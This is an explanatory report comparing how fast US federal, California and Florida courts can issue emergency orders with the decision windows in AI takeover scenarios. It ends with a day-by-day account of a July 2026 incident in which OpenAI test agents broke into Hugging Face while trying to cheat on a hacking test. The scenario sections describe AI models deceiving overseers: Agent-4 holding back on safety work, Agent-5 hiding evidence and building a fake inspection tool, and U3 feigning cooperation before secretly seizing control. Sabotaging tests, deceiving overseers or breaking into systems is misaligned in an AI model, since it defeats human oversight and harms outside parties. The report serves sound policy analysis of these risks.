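# How fast US courts can act in an emergency, compared with the time AI takeover scenarios allow

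## The emergency orders US courts can issue and how long each takes

US courts can order a person, company or government agency to stop doing something before a trial, which lawyers call interim relief. Some orders last a few days and others last until the lawsuit ends. Judges have issued them in trademark and deportation cases, among others. In 2026, plaintiffs began asking courts to use the same powers against frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

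Those requests stem from a concern about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. In scenarios of how this could happen, the decisive choices fall within periods that range from hours to years. Each scenario has a decision window, which is the time between when someone could act on a danger and when acting would no longer change the outcome. A court order helps only if a judge issues it inside that window and the people under it obey. How fast a judge can issue one depends on procedure, which is mostly the same for disputes about AI as for other disputes.

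### The route of an urgent case

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what the defendant did and which law that broke. Months or years of evidence-gathering usually follow. A plaintiff who cannot wait that long files a motion (a formal request to the judge) with the complaint or soon after it, asking for a temporary restraining order (TRO), a preliminary injunction, or both. A TRO is a short emergency order that keeps the situation unchanged until a judge can hear both sides. A court issues a preliminary injunction after the defendant has had notice and a chance to be heard, and the injunction normally lasts until the court decides the case. Whoever loses can ask a court of appeals to suspend or reverse the order and can then apply to the Supreme Court.

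These orders are unusual because the judge is using the force of law against someone whom no court has yet found liable. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, says the main justification is that a defendant could otherwise use the slowness of litigation to do something irreversible, such as demolishing the house the lawsuit is about, and leave the judge with nothing useful to order at the end. He argues that a preliminary injunction usually has no substitute for preventing this. A judge would face the same sort of problem if a developer were about to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because anyone could then copy them.

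A 2025 dispute over education grants went from a TRO to a Supreme Court ruling in 25 days. The Education Department had ended nearly all the grants under two programs, and eight states sued. On March 10 Judge Myong Joun in Boston issued a TRO that restored some $65 million to recipients in those states, Education Week (2025) reported, and on March 28 he held a hearing on a preliminary injunction. The federal court of appeals in Boston had meanwhile refused to suspend the TRO. The government applied to the Supreme Court on March 26, according to Law Week Colorado's *US Supreme Court Stays Federal Order*, and the justices ruled in its favor nine days later, on April 4.

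### Rule 65, step by step

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs temporary restraining orders (TROs) and preliminary injunctions in federal trial courts. The University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* contains the rule's current text.

A judge may issue a temporary restraining order (TRO) ex parte, meaning without hearing the other side, only if two conditions are met. First, sworn facts must clearly show that the plaintiff will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the other side can respond. Irreparable harm is harm that money awarded later could not make good. Second, the plaintiff's lawyer must certify in writing any efforts made to notify the other side and why the judge should not require notice. Such orders have become uncommon. Lindley, Bronson and White find in *Appealing Temporary Restraining Orders* that most modern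 TROs, especially those against governments, follow some sort of hearing.

A judge who issues a TRO without notice must record the date and hour, describe the injury and explain why it is irreparable. The order expires after 14 days at most, unless the judge extends it for the same length of time for good cause or the restrained party agrees to a longer extension. Judge Joun's order followed this schedule. He issued it on March 10 and extended it on March 24, so it would have expired on April 7.

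During those two to four weeks, the judge must set the preliminary-injunction hearing for the earliest possible time, ahead of everything except older matters of the same kind. If the plaintiff does not pursue the injunction at that hearing, the judge must dissolve the TRO. Before the hearing, the restrained party can ask the judge to dissolve or modify the order on two days' notice, or less if the judge permits. If the dispute is simple enough, the judge can merge the hearing with the trial and decide the entire case.

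Before a temporary restraining order or preliminary injunction takes effect, any plaintiff other than the federal government must give security in an amount the judge considers proper to cover the other side's costs and damages if the order turns out to have been wrong. Rule 65 sets no amount or cap, so the judge has wide discretion. This could be a serious obstacle for a private plaintiff who wants a court to halt a large training run, since the developer would presumably ask for security on the scale of its losses.

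The order binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone else in active concert with them, if they have actual notice of it. It does not bind anyone else, so a TRO against one frontier developer would leave its competitors free to continue training unless the plaintiff sued them too. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges may generally protect only the plaintiffs who sued. Anyone who disobeys an order that binds them risks contempt, for which a judge can impose fines or jail.

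Judges must also describe the forbidden act in reasonable detail in the order itself, rather than refer to the complaint. An order to "stop building dangerous AI" would be too vague. The judge would have to define "training" or "release," probably within days and with little technical help.

### The *Winter* test for a preliminary injunction

What a plaintiff must prove comes from a case about whales. In 2007 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the US Navy over its use of sonar in training exercises off southern California, and a trial judge restricted the sonar by preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court removed the two restrictions that the Navy still contested. In the opinion, which appears on Justia's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a plaintiff must establish:

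- that the plaintiff is likely to win the case in the end;
- that irreparable harm is likely without the injunction;
- that the balance of hardships favors the plaintiff;
- that an injunction is in the public interest.

Even if the sonar was likely to harm the whales, the Navy's need to train its crews against enemy submarines outweighed that harm.

The lower courts had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm where the plaintiff had a strong legal claim, which the majority called too lenient. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, would have kept a sliding scale, on which a very strong claim can make up for a lower likelihood of harm. The difference matters in lawsuits over catastrophic AI risk, because a plaintiff whose best evidence is an expert forecast that disaster is possible would probably fail the majority's test, however large the disaster. The majority also deferred heavily to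 senior officers' predictions about military readiness, and a developer with defense contracts could try to invoke that deference.

One passage in *Winter* helps plaintiffs. The majority thought it relevant that the Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years, so this was not a new activity "with completely unknown effects on the environment". A plaintiff could fairly argue that training a model more capable than any before it is such an activity.

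Federal judges still apply *Winter*, but Bray proposes rewriting the doctrine. When the aim is to keep an irreversible act from defeating the case, he thinks judges should give the most weight to irreparable harm and the balance of hardships, and consider the strength of the legal claim only because it affects how likely each side's harm is. He also warns judges against trying to prevent every interim harm.

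*Winter* was also slow, with more than a year and a half between the lawsuit and the Supreme Court's ruling in November 2008. The disputed exercises ran only through January 2009. Before the Supreme Court ruled, the court of appeals suspended the first injunction, then sent it back as too broad, and the trial judge wrote a second one. For most of that time, these interim rulings determined what the Navy could do.

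### Suspending an order: *Nken* and the stay

A company or agency under an injunction will usually want a stay pending appeal, which suspends the order while the appeal is heard. The Supreme Court set out the standard in *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Judges consider whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to succeed, whether it will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most. Nken had asked the courts to delay his deportation while they considered his case, and the Court held that deportation alone is not irreparable injury because a deported person who later wins can return.

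The test for a stay closely resembles the *Winter* test, but a court uses an injunction to order someone to act or not to act, and a stay to suspend the order or judgment that gives someone the authority to act. If a judge forbade a developer to train a model and an appeals court stayed that injunction, the developer could resume training at once, even though nobody had decided that the training was lawful.

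The Supreme Court uses the same factors for its own emergency rulings, as Justice Gorsuch stated in a 2024 case from Idaho quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The Court handles urgent applications on its emergency docket, with short briefs and usually no oral argument. The Volokh Conspiracy adds that the justices rarely explain how they reached a result there. Their decisions are therefore hard to predict from the factors alone.

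### Appeals, administrative stays and single justices

Federal law (28 U.S.C. § 1292(a)(1)) allows an immediate appeal from an order that grants or refuses an injunction, but TROs have traditionally fallen outside it. Lindley and colleagues trace this exception to a historical accident. The TRO that Congress created in 1872 was issued without a hearing, and the appeals statute of 1891 covered only orders made "upon a hearing". Congress dropped those words in 1948, but the change apparently went unnoticed. Judges kept refusing the appeals because a TRO rests on a thin record and usually expires before an appeals court could finish reviewing it.

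Some temporary restraining orders (TROs) can be appealed. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the Supreme Court treated an order labeled a TRO as an appealable injunction because it had outlasted the time allowed by Rule 65 and both sides had already argued the matter. *Carson v. American Brands* (1981) allowed appeals of orders that have the practical effect of an injunction if they threaten serious harm that a later appeal could not undo. In 2025 the Court twice allowed challenges to TROs with almost no explanation, once in *Department of Education v. California*, about education grants, and once in a case about deportations. Justice Jackson, dissenting in the grants case, objected that the order had only three days left to run.

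Lindley and colleagues would go further, allowing an appeal from any TRO that follows a hearing, though they concede that many such appeals would become moot because the order would lapse before judges could rule. Their critics have a reasonable point about the thin record. Without an appeal, one trial judge can block a defendant from acting for two weeks, and perhaps four, whereas an appeal can bring the defendant before a higher court within days. After the 2025 rulings, a defendant with a good claim of serious harm has a fair chance of getting that appeal.

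Appeals courts seldom review a plaintiff's appeal from the denial of a temporary restraining order (TRO), because a ruling on the preliminary injunction usually follows soon and can be appealed.

Under Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, a party that wants a stay or an injunction during an appeal must ordinarily ask the trial judge first. It can go directly to the court of appeals if asking the trial judge first would be impracticable. A panel of appellate judges normally decides the request, but a single judge may do so in an exceptional case when there is no time to assemble a panel.

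An administrative stay briefly suspends an order while a court considers whether to grant a stay pending appeal. Lindley and colleagues cite one that Chief Justice Roberts issued alone on February 26, 2025, in a dispute over foreign-aid payments. This may be the most important tool when hours matter, because one judge can use it before deciding who is likely to win. A developer under a restraining order could ask for it as readily as a government could.

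An application to the Supreme Court goes first to the justice responsible for the part of the country where the case arose. That justice can act alone or refer the matter to all nine. The Court's rules normally require applicants to have first sought the same relief from a lower court. According to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jean Marc Nken, Petitioner v. Eric H. Holder, Jr., Attorney General* (2008), Nken applied on November 7, two days after the lower court's decision. On November 10 the Chief Justice asked the government to respond within a week. He received the response on November 17 and referred the application to the full Court on November 24. The justices then stayed the deportation and took up the case, which they decided the following April. Davis, writing on SCOTUSblog, found that some applications take days and others months.

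### California and Florida

Plaintiffs have asked state courts in California and Florida to restrain AI developers. Rule 65 does not apply in those courts unless the defendant gets the case moved to federal court. The state rules are broadly similar but differ in several details that affect speed.

In California, section 527 of the Code of Civil Procedure governs TROs. A plaintiff who wants one without notice must show by sworn facts that great or irreparable injury will occur before the other side can respond, and must explain under oath why notice was not given. The other side usually does get notice, because the state's court rules require it by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing, except in exceptional circumstances. California lawyers call a hearing "ex parte" even when the other side has had this short notice. After issuing a TRO without notice, the judge must hold the preliminary-injunction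 hearing within 15 days, or within 22 days for good cause.

California judges then weigh how likely the plaintiff is to win against how much each side would suffer in the meantime, and a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. This is close to the sliding scale Justice Ginsburg favored in *Winter*, and it is probably the easier test for a plaintiff with uncertain evidence of an enormous harm. Section 529 requires security once the judge grants an injunction.

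Courts distinguish prohibitory injunctions, which stop someone from acting, from mandatory ones, which make someone act. National Law Review reports that courts strongly disfavor mandatory injunctions early in a case. In California, an appeal also automatically suspends a mandatory injunction but leaves a prohibitory one in force, a rule the state's Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021). Under this rule, an order to stop training a model would stay in force after an appeal was filed, while an order to delete the model would not take effect until the appeal ended. Lawyers would no doubt dispute whether a given order was prohibitory or mandatory.

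Florida has only one type of emergency order, the temporary injunction, under Rule 1.610 of its Rules of Civil Procedure. The conditions for issuing one without notice closely follow the federal wording, but the Florida injunction has no 14-day expiry and remains in effect until the judge orders otherwise. If the restrained party moves to dissolve the injunction and applies for a hearing, the judge must hold one within five days. The plaintiff must show a substantial likelihood of success, likely irreparable harm, that money would not be an adequate remedy, and that the injunction serves the public interest. Private plaintiffs must post a bond unless the injunction serves solely to prevent physical injury or abuse of a person. A plaintiff who says that AI endangers lives might try to use that exception.

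Both states allow an immediate appeal from an order that grants or refuses an injunction. To reach the US Supreme Court, a party must normally go through the state's higher courts first and must raise a question of federal law.

### How long judges take in practice

Most of these rules limit how long an order may last or set how soon a hearing must follow, but they set no deadline for ruling on the first request. Some judges rule very quickly. The first TRO against President Trump's executive order on birthright citizenship came on January 23, 2025, three days after he signed it, and in the deportation-flights case that March a judge ruled within hours.

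Preliminary injunctions take much longer. Law Street Media's *Report Reveals High Bar for Preliminary Injunctions*, an undated summary of more than 12,000 federal orders, puts the average time from motion to ruling at about two months and reports that judges deny 63 percent of requests outright. LegalMetric, a company that sells court statistics, examined 152 decisions on contested motions in Arizona trademark cases and found an average of 3.6 months. Both are commercial counts, not academic studies, and neither gives a separate figure for TROs. They also mix urgent cases with less urgent ones, so the averages are a poor guide to how quickly a judge would act if told that a model was about to escape its developer's control.

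Speed also varies by district. The Eastern District of Virginia has been called the "Rocket Docket" since the 1950s, when one of its judges began holding court on Saturdays and holidays. In 2023, a judge there decided a preliminary-injunction motion in one week, giving the defendant six days to respond and ruling from the bench the next day, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2023). The federal court in northern Illinois is among the slowest on these motions, according to Law Street Media's *Analytics Reveal the Fastest Federal Courts in the Nation*, probably because trademark owners file so many of them there. Interim relief lets plaintiffs avoid the wait for a ruling on the whole case. Summary judgment, which provides such a ruling without a trial, takes an average of 131 days in the fastest federal district and 289 in the slowest, according to the same article.

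The table sets the legal limits beside these durations. Where only single cases are available, it names the case.

| Step | Legal minimum or limit | How long it has taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal TRO | No minimum; without notice, 14 days at most, extendable for a like period | Three days after the executive order on birthright citizenship | Limit: University of Iowa; date of the TRO: Lindley and colleagues |
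| Motion to dissolve a TRO issued without notice | Two days' notice, or less if the judge permits | Depends on the judge | University of Iowa |
| Federal preliminary injunction | Notice required; no deadline for the ruling | About two months on average; 3.6 months in Arizona trademark cases; one week in a fast Virginia case | Limit: University of Iowa; durations: Law Street Media, LegalMetric, Troutman Pepper |
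| Stay from a federal court of appeals | No fixed period; ordinarily ask the trial judge first | Refused within 16 days of the TRO in the education-grants case | Limit: Appellate Rule 8; dates: Education Week, Law Week Colorado |
| Supreme Court application | No fixed period | Nine days to a ruling in the education-grants case; 17 days to referral in *Nken* | Law Week Colorado; U.S. Supreme Court |
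| Full Supreme Court decision | No fixed period | Five and a half months from the application in *Nken*; more than a year and a half from the lawsuit in *Winter* | U.S. Supreme Court and FindLaw; Justia |
| California TRO without notice | Injunction hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good cause | The limit largely sets the pace | Code of Civil Procedure, section 527 |
| Florida temporary injunction without notice | No fixed expiry; hearing within five days of a request on a motion to dissolve | Depends on when the restrained party asks | Florida Rule of Civil Procedure 1.610 |

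## How long the decisive choices last in AI takeover scenarios

Researchers and forecasters write AI takeover scenarios to show, step by step, how people could lose control to AI systems. A few scenarios name specific months, companies and votes, so a reader can estimate how long each decision window stays open. Others give no dates. The writers chose the timing in every scenario, and different assumptions about AI research would have produced different lengths. The windows below are therefore assumptions to compare with the courts' pace, and they don't show how long people would have in a real crisis.

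### *AI 2027*, from discovery to loss of control

The scenario with the most detailed dates is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose successive models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, do more and more of its AI research. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind by August 2027. The story splits into two endings in October 2027.

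The pace of the story comes from a "progress multiplier", which compares how fast a company improves its training methods with AI help and without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September. If a court took a week to issue a TRO that September, OpenBrain would make about as much progress in that week as it would make in a year without AI.

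In September 2027 OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones the company tried to give it. Agent-4 does better on some safety-research tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is processing ideas about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The company's safety researchers circulate a memo and ask to stop using Agent-4 until they have run more tests. The leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could give DeepCent the lead.

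In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times. Congress sends subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee hears from the worried researchers and their opponents, then votes 6–4. In the "race" ending, the majority keeps Agent-4 in use. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. "AI 2027" says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

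Because the story gives months and not days, the gaps between these events can only be ranges:

- from the discovery to the leak, 1 to 60 days;
- from the leak to the committee's vote, 30 days at most;
- from the leak to the last month of human control, 31 days if control ends on December 1 and up to 91 if it lasts until December 31;
- from the discovery to that same month, 62 to 121 days.

The time for getting honest evidence is shorter. From November, Agent-5 predicts what would make the committee stop the project and keeps the committee from seeing it. It builds a fake tool for inspecting a model's internals, which gives correct results in every test but wrongly reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. A judge who ordered OpenBrain to produce its safety records in December would presumably have received the same misleading evidence. Anyone who needed reliable records from the company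 would have had between 1 and 60 days after the leak, depending on when in November Agent-5 went into use.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, but OpenBrain does not shut Agent-4 down at once. It first locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers to question isolated copies saved one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on. The copies can no longer keep their stories consistent, and their lies give OpenBrain's leaders enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. This seems to take a few weeks, since the company also spends October training a weaker and more transparent replacement. Locking the memory is a temporary, partial restriction that produces the evidence for a permanent one, and a TRO serves much the same purpose.

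The physical harm in the race ending comes much later. Agent-5 prefers reliability to speed, so it avoids an open coup and makes itself useful to officials. Its successor releases biological weapons in mid-2030, about two and a half years after people lose control. In between, most people see cures for diseases, rapid economic growth and a peace treaty with China. This would be a problem for a plaintiff, who must show that irreparable harm is likely. At the point when an order could still work, the evidence would be a disputed memo and some expert forecasts, and overwhelming evidence would come too late for an order to help.

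### Who knows enough to sue, and where courts appear

Until the leak, few people in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario could have gone to court. Apart from Chinese spies, only about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials have full knowledge of Agent-2. In May 2027, new security rules push out employees who sympathize with AI safety, because officials fear they might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to examine OpenBrain's models before deployment, but OpenBrain takes "deployment" to mean external release, so the institute learns nothing about models that OpenBrain uses only internally.

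After the leak, the public knows that Agent-4 exists, that OpenBrain's researchers distrust it, and that tests show it could help make biological weapons. A plaintiff could cite all of this in a complaint, but nobody in the story does, and no judge rules on anything in either ending.

AI 2027 mentions courts only in passing. When OpenBrain briefs the government in February 2027, the scenario describes the executive branch as basically the only actor that can stop the company. In a footnote, it dismisses Congress and the courts as "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop." In the slowdown ending, members of the Oversight Committee worry in March 2028 that Congress, the public and the courts would object if the committee decided who won the presidential election.

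Of the footnote's three reasons, being out of the loop is a real obstacle until October 2027 and a much smaller one afterwards. Deference is also plausible, because OpenBrain works for the Defense Department and the Supreme Court told judges in *Winter* to respect military judgments. Slowness is a weaker reason, because judges have issued TROs within hours or days and even the shortest version of the window after the leak lasts a month. A preliminary injunction is less likely to come in time, since the federal average is about two months and a ruling could easily arrive after December.

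AI 2027 treats lawsuits as a serious obstacle to the government. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing companies and transfer most of their computing power to OpenBrain. According to a footnote, this is possible because the companies' leaders cooperate and do not sue. According to an earlier note, the plan would be a huge political and legal nightmare if they resisted. If lawsuits could delay the President in November 2027, it is hard to see why nobody tries suing OpenBrain in October. AI 2027 does not seem to explore that possibility.

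### Windows of hours and days

Some choices in *AI 2027* leave far less time. In February 2027, Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2. They use an insider's credentials to copy pieces of the file from 25 servers at once, and each piece leaves the data center in less than five minutes. The theft takes under two hours from the first breach to the last transfer. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company, which tells the White House. A court could do little to stop the theft even if a judge were available at once, because the thieves work for a foreign state and would ignore the order. To help, it would have to act before the theft, for instance by requiring better security.

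In July 2027, OpenBrain gives outside evaluators a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, seven days before it goes on sale, which leaves a week to block the release. One evaluator trains the model further on public data about biological weapons and finds it alarmingly good at helping amateurs design them. OpenBrain releases it anyway. This looks like the dangerous moment in the story best suited to an emergency order, because people outside the company have test results and the company has a planned release date. The release is also partly reversible, because customers use the model on OpenBrain's servers and never receive its weights. If OpenBrain had published the weights instead, an order would have had to come in the week before publication.

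The authors think a misaligned AI is more likely to stay in its data center and earn trust than to escape, since people might notice an escape, though they say they could be wrong. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test in July 2026, so a court may well have to deal with break-ins too.

### Clymer's two years and the story of Sable

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) tells a story that spans about two years, starting in early 2025. Its author, Joshua Clymer, works on technical AI safety at Redwood Research (Cognitive Revolution, *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*). In the story, a developer trains a powerful model, U3, through repeated rounds of self-improvement, and U3 rapidly automates the developer's research. Some people worry about U3's goals and about its reasoning, which they cannot interpret, but the developer ignores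 most of these worries because it is competing with other companies and countries. U3 acts cooperatively to hide its real goals until it is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, and then secretly takes control of the developer's computer systems.

Clymer's whole story spans two years, so the decision window must be shorter. It opens when people first have reason to doubt U3 and closes when U3 secretly controls the systems its developer would need to stop it. The developer makes the decisions throughout that period. A lawsuit would depend on an employee telling outsiders about the early worries, because the takeover itself produces no public event a plaintiff could point to.

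Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story about a model named Sable. The story begins when a company, Galvanic, finishes training Sable, according to SuperSummary's study guide of the same name. Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable a long-term memory and a "parallel scaling law", meaning it performs better the more machines it runs on at once, rather than a progress multiplier like OpenBrain's. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes both features and explains why a retelling of the story changed them. The retelling's makers argue that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without a major design breakthrough.

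*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, says the book deliberately tells an especially slow and comprehensible story among the plausible ones. If Galvanic had instead told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, the page says, the plot could have gone straight from the opening of chapter 7, when Sable is new, to the events of chapter 9, when it is superintelligent. It compares such a leap to the morning of August 6, 1945, when the world learned of the atomic bomb.

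In that faster version, the last useful decision is Galvanic's instruction to Sable. People outside the company would have no leak to alert them and nothing to sue over, unless Galvanic had announced its plan or a law already required it to ask permission. A court could help only if someone had sued over the training run before it finished. That plaintiff would have to rely on general evidence about the danger of advanced AI, because nobody would yet know anything about Sable in particular.

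### Several companies at once

OpenBrain, Clymer's developer and Galvanic are each the most important company in their scenarios. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* starts from a four-way race between January and April 2027, with three dominant companies in the United States, including Elaris Labs, which has just released a flagship agent. This is closer to the present industry, and it makes a court's task harder. An order against Elaris Labs alone would not stop its two American rivals. Suing all three might still be quick, but each would have its own lawyers and facts, and each could ask a higher court for a stay. The fourth competitor, outside the country, would be beyond the court's reach.

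### Accounts with no clear moment of decision

Some writers doubt that there will be a recognizable crisis. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes a slow decline that begins as AI systems get better and better at meeting easily measured goals, such as raising profits, lowering the number of reported crimes or increasing people's reported satisfaction. Eventually a company raises its profits mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and a police force lowers reported crime by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people notice these problems, choose better measures and restrict the worst abuses. As the systems grow more complex, people need AI to make these corrections too, and that AI also starts to pursue easily measured goals.

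Christiano gives no dates and no research speed-up, and he says there may never be a point at which most people agree that things have gone wrong. Companies, investors, officials and voters each make many small decisions. Outsiders know roughly what insiders know, and both have a vague sense that something is off while people really are getting richer. He mentions law enforcement and legislation but no judges, lawsuits or injunctions. A court's speed would hardly matter in this account, because the difficulty is finding a defendant whose conduct causes a specific and likely harm. Much of the damage comes from lawful behavior by thousands of organizations. Ordinary lawsuits would probably do the most good while people can still correct individual abuses, a period that could last for years.

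Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even incremental progress in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, as AI replaces the human work those systems have depended on. The loss could become irreversible without any AI system planning a coup. Courts are part of the state, so on this view they might gradually lose their power along with other institutions, even if they ruled quickly.

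The second half of Christiano's account is faster. Some AI systems may come to seek influence for its own sake, and they would behave well as long as that served them. Once society depends on them so much that it could not recover if many failed together, their incentives change. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures that leaves no chance to correct course. Christiano does not say how long the chain lasts. He thinks there may be earlier warnings, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But he worries that if people fix small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to act.

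He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that the institutions below them ignore it. A judge would be in the same or a worse position, because courts depend on other people to carry out their orders.

### The windows side by side

The table runs roughly from the shortest window to the longest. Where an author gives no length, it describes the sequence of events instead.

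| Scenario and window | Length | Who decides | What outsiders know | Assumed research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: theft of Agent-2's weights | Under two hours | The thieves; OpenBrain can only react | Nothing | About 3 times |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: faster version of the Sable story | No length given; superintelligence may follow directly from one instruction | Galvanic | Nothing, unless Galvanic announces its plan | No multiplier; Sable improves with more machines |
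| Christiano: chain of automation failures | No length given; rapid | Nobody, once it starts | The destruction is obvious | None given |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: outside tests to release of Agent-3-mini | One week | OpenBrain | Evaluators have the bioweapons results | Between 10 and 25 times |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: leak to committee vote | 30 days at most | Company leaders and officials | The memo and some test results | About 50 times |
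| Kokotajlo and colleagues: leak to last month of control | 31 to 91 days | The same committee, increasingly on Agent-5's advice | The memo, then reassuring evidence from Agent-5 | 50 times or more |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: discovery to last month of control | 62 to 121 days | OpenBrain, then the committee | Nothing until the leak | 50 times or more |
| Clymer: first worries to secret control | Part of a two-year story | The developer | Little, because U3 takes control secretly | Rapid automation of research |
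| Christiano: slow decline | Probably years, with no clear end | Companies, investors, officials and voters | A vague sense that something is wrong | None given |
| Kulveit and colleagues: gradual loss of influence | Probably years, with no clear end | Many institutions at once | Much of it happens in public | Steady progress is enough |

### The dispute over speed

The short windows in *AI 2027* depend on AI speeding up AI research. *AI 2027* starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. By those measurements, the length had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months since. If the trend kept accelerating, by March 2027 AI could handle tasks that would take a skilled person years, and *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will match the best human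 coders at that point.

They then estimate how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, and shorten each estimate to account for AI's help. If a step would take human researchers ten years, a company working 50 times faster would finish it in about 73 days. In the scenario, AI passes the best human coders in March 2027 and the best human AI researchers in August, and is much better than people at every mental task by December.

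Competition and secrecy further shorten the time for these choices. DeepCent is two months behind, so OpenBrain's leaders believe even a brief pause could lose them the race. OpenBrain also gains more from using its best models for research than from selling them, so the public sees only older systems.

Critics doubt that research can accelerate this much, because experiments need chips, electricity and time, which faster thinking does not supply. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept part of this objection. In their scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, but progress speeds up only about 50 times because the company lacks the computing power to run more experiments. They also expect returns to diminish as researchers use up the available improvements. If either limit were tighter than they assume, the months between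 the leak and the loss of control could become years.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organizations take a long time to change how they work. This is a good reason to expect years of warning in Christiano's slow account. The argument is weaker against *AI 2027*, where the decisive steps happen inside one company that starts using each new model immediately.

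Measurements from 2026 suggest that the dates in *AI 2027* are too early, though they do not show how long the scenario's windows would last. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, but warns that METR's tests are unreliable beyond that length. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take seven more doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the AI Futures Project's own *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, put it at 4 to 4.5 months. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested the model, an 89-day doubling time reaches a working year around December 2027, and a four-month doubling time reaches it around July 2028. Both are well after the scenario's date of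 March 2027, and the scenario also requires AI to succeed 80 percent of the time, which is harder. If the trend accelerates, both dates would be earlier.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that if AI takes longer to match the best coders, the later milestones are probably harder to reach as well. A later start is therefore some evidence of a slower crisis, though it does not guarantee courts more time once the crisis begins.

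People might also have less time than the scenario allows. AI 2027 says it is very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming, in which case there would be no memo and no leak. It also says that AI could go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything up to five times faster or slower than in the story. If every event moved in proportion, the 31 to 91 days after the leak would shrink to between 6 and 18 days, or stretch to between 5 and 15 months. But people would not speed up in proportion, because a reporter would still have to check the memo and officials would still have to set up a committee. In the fastest version, people might lose control before the committee had met.

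## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, day by day

The scenarios' timings are assumptions, but an incident in July 2026 provides real dates to compare with them. OpenAI was running AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Times are in UTC, four hours ahead of Washington in summer.

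### From the break-in to OpenAI's admission

The agents first reached the open internet on July 8. At 4:38 on Saturday, July 11, they obtained private information from Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon they gained control of one server, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part and found that the attack wound down on July 12, when many of the test runs ended. OpenAI dates the last of the attack to July 13. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13 and presumably includes the agents' preparations.

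The public first heard of the break-in on Thursday, July 16, from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then the company had removed the intruder, closed the flaws and reported the incident to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used or who was running it.

OpenAI did not know either, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16, based on OpenAI's August 5 talk at the Black Hat security conference.

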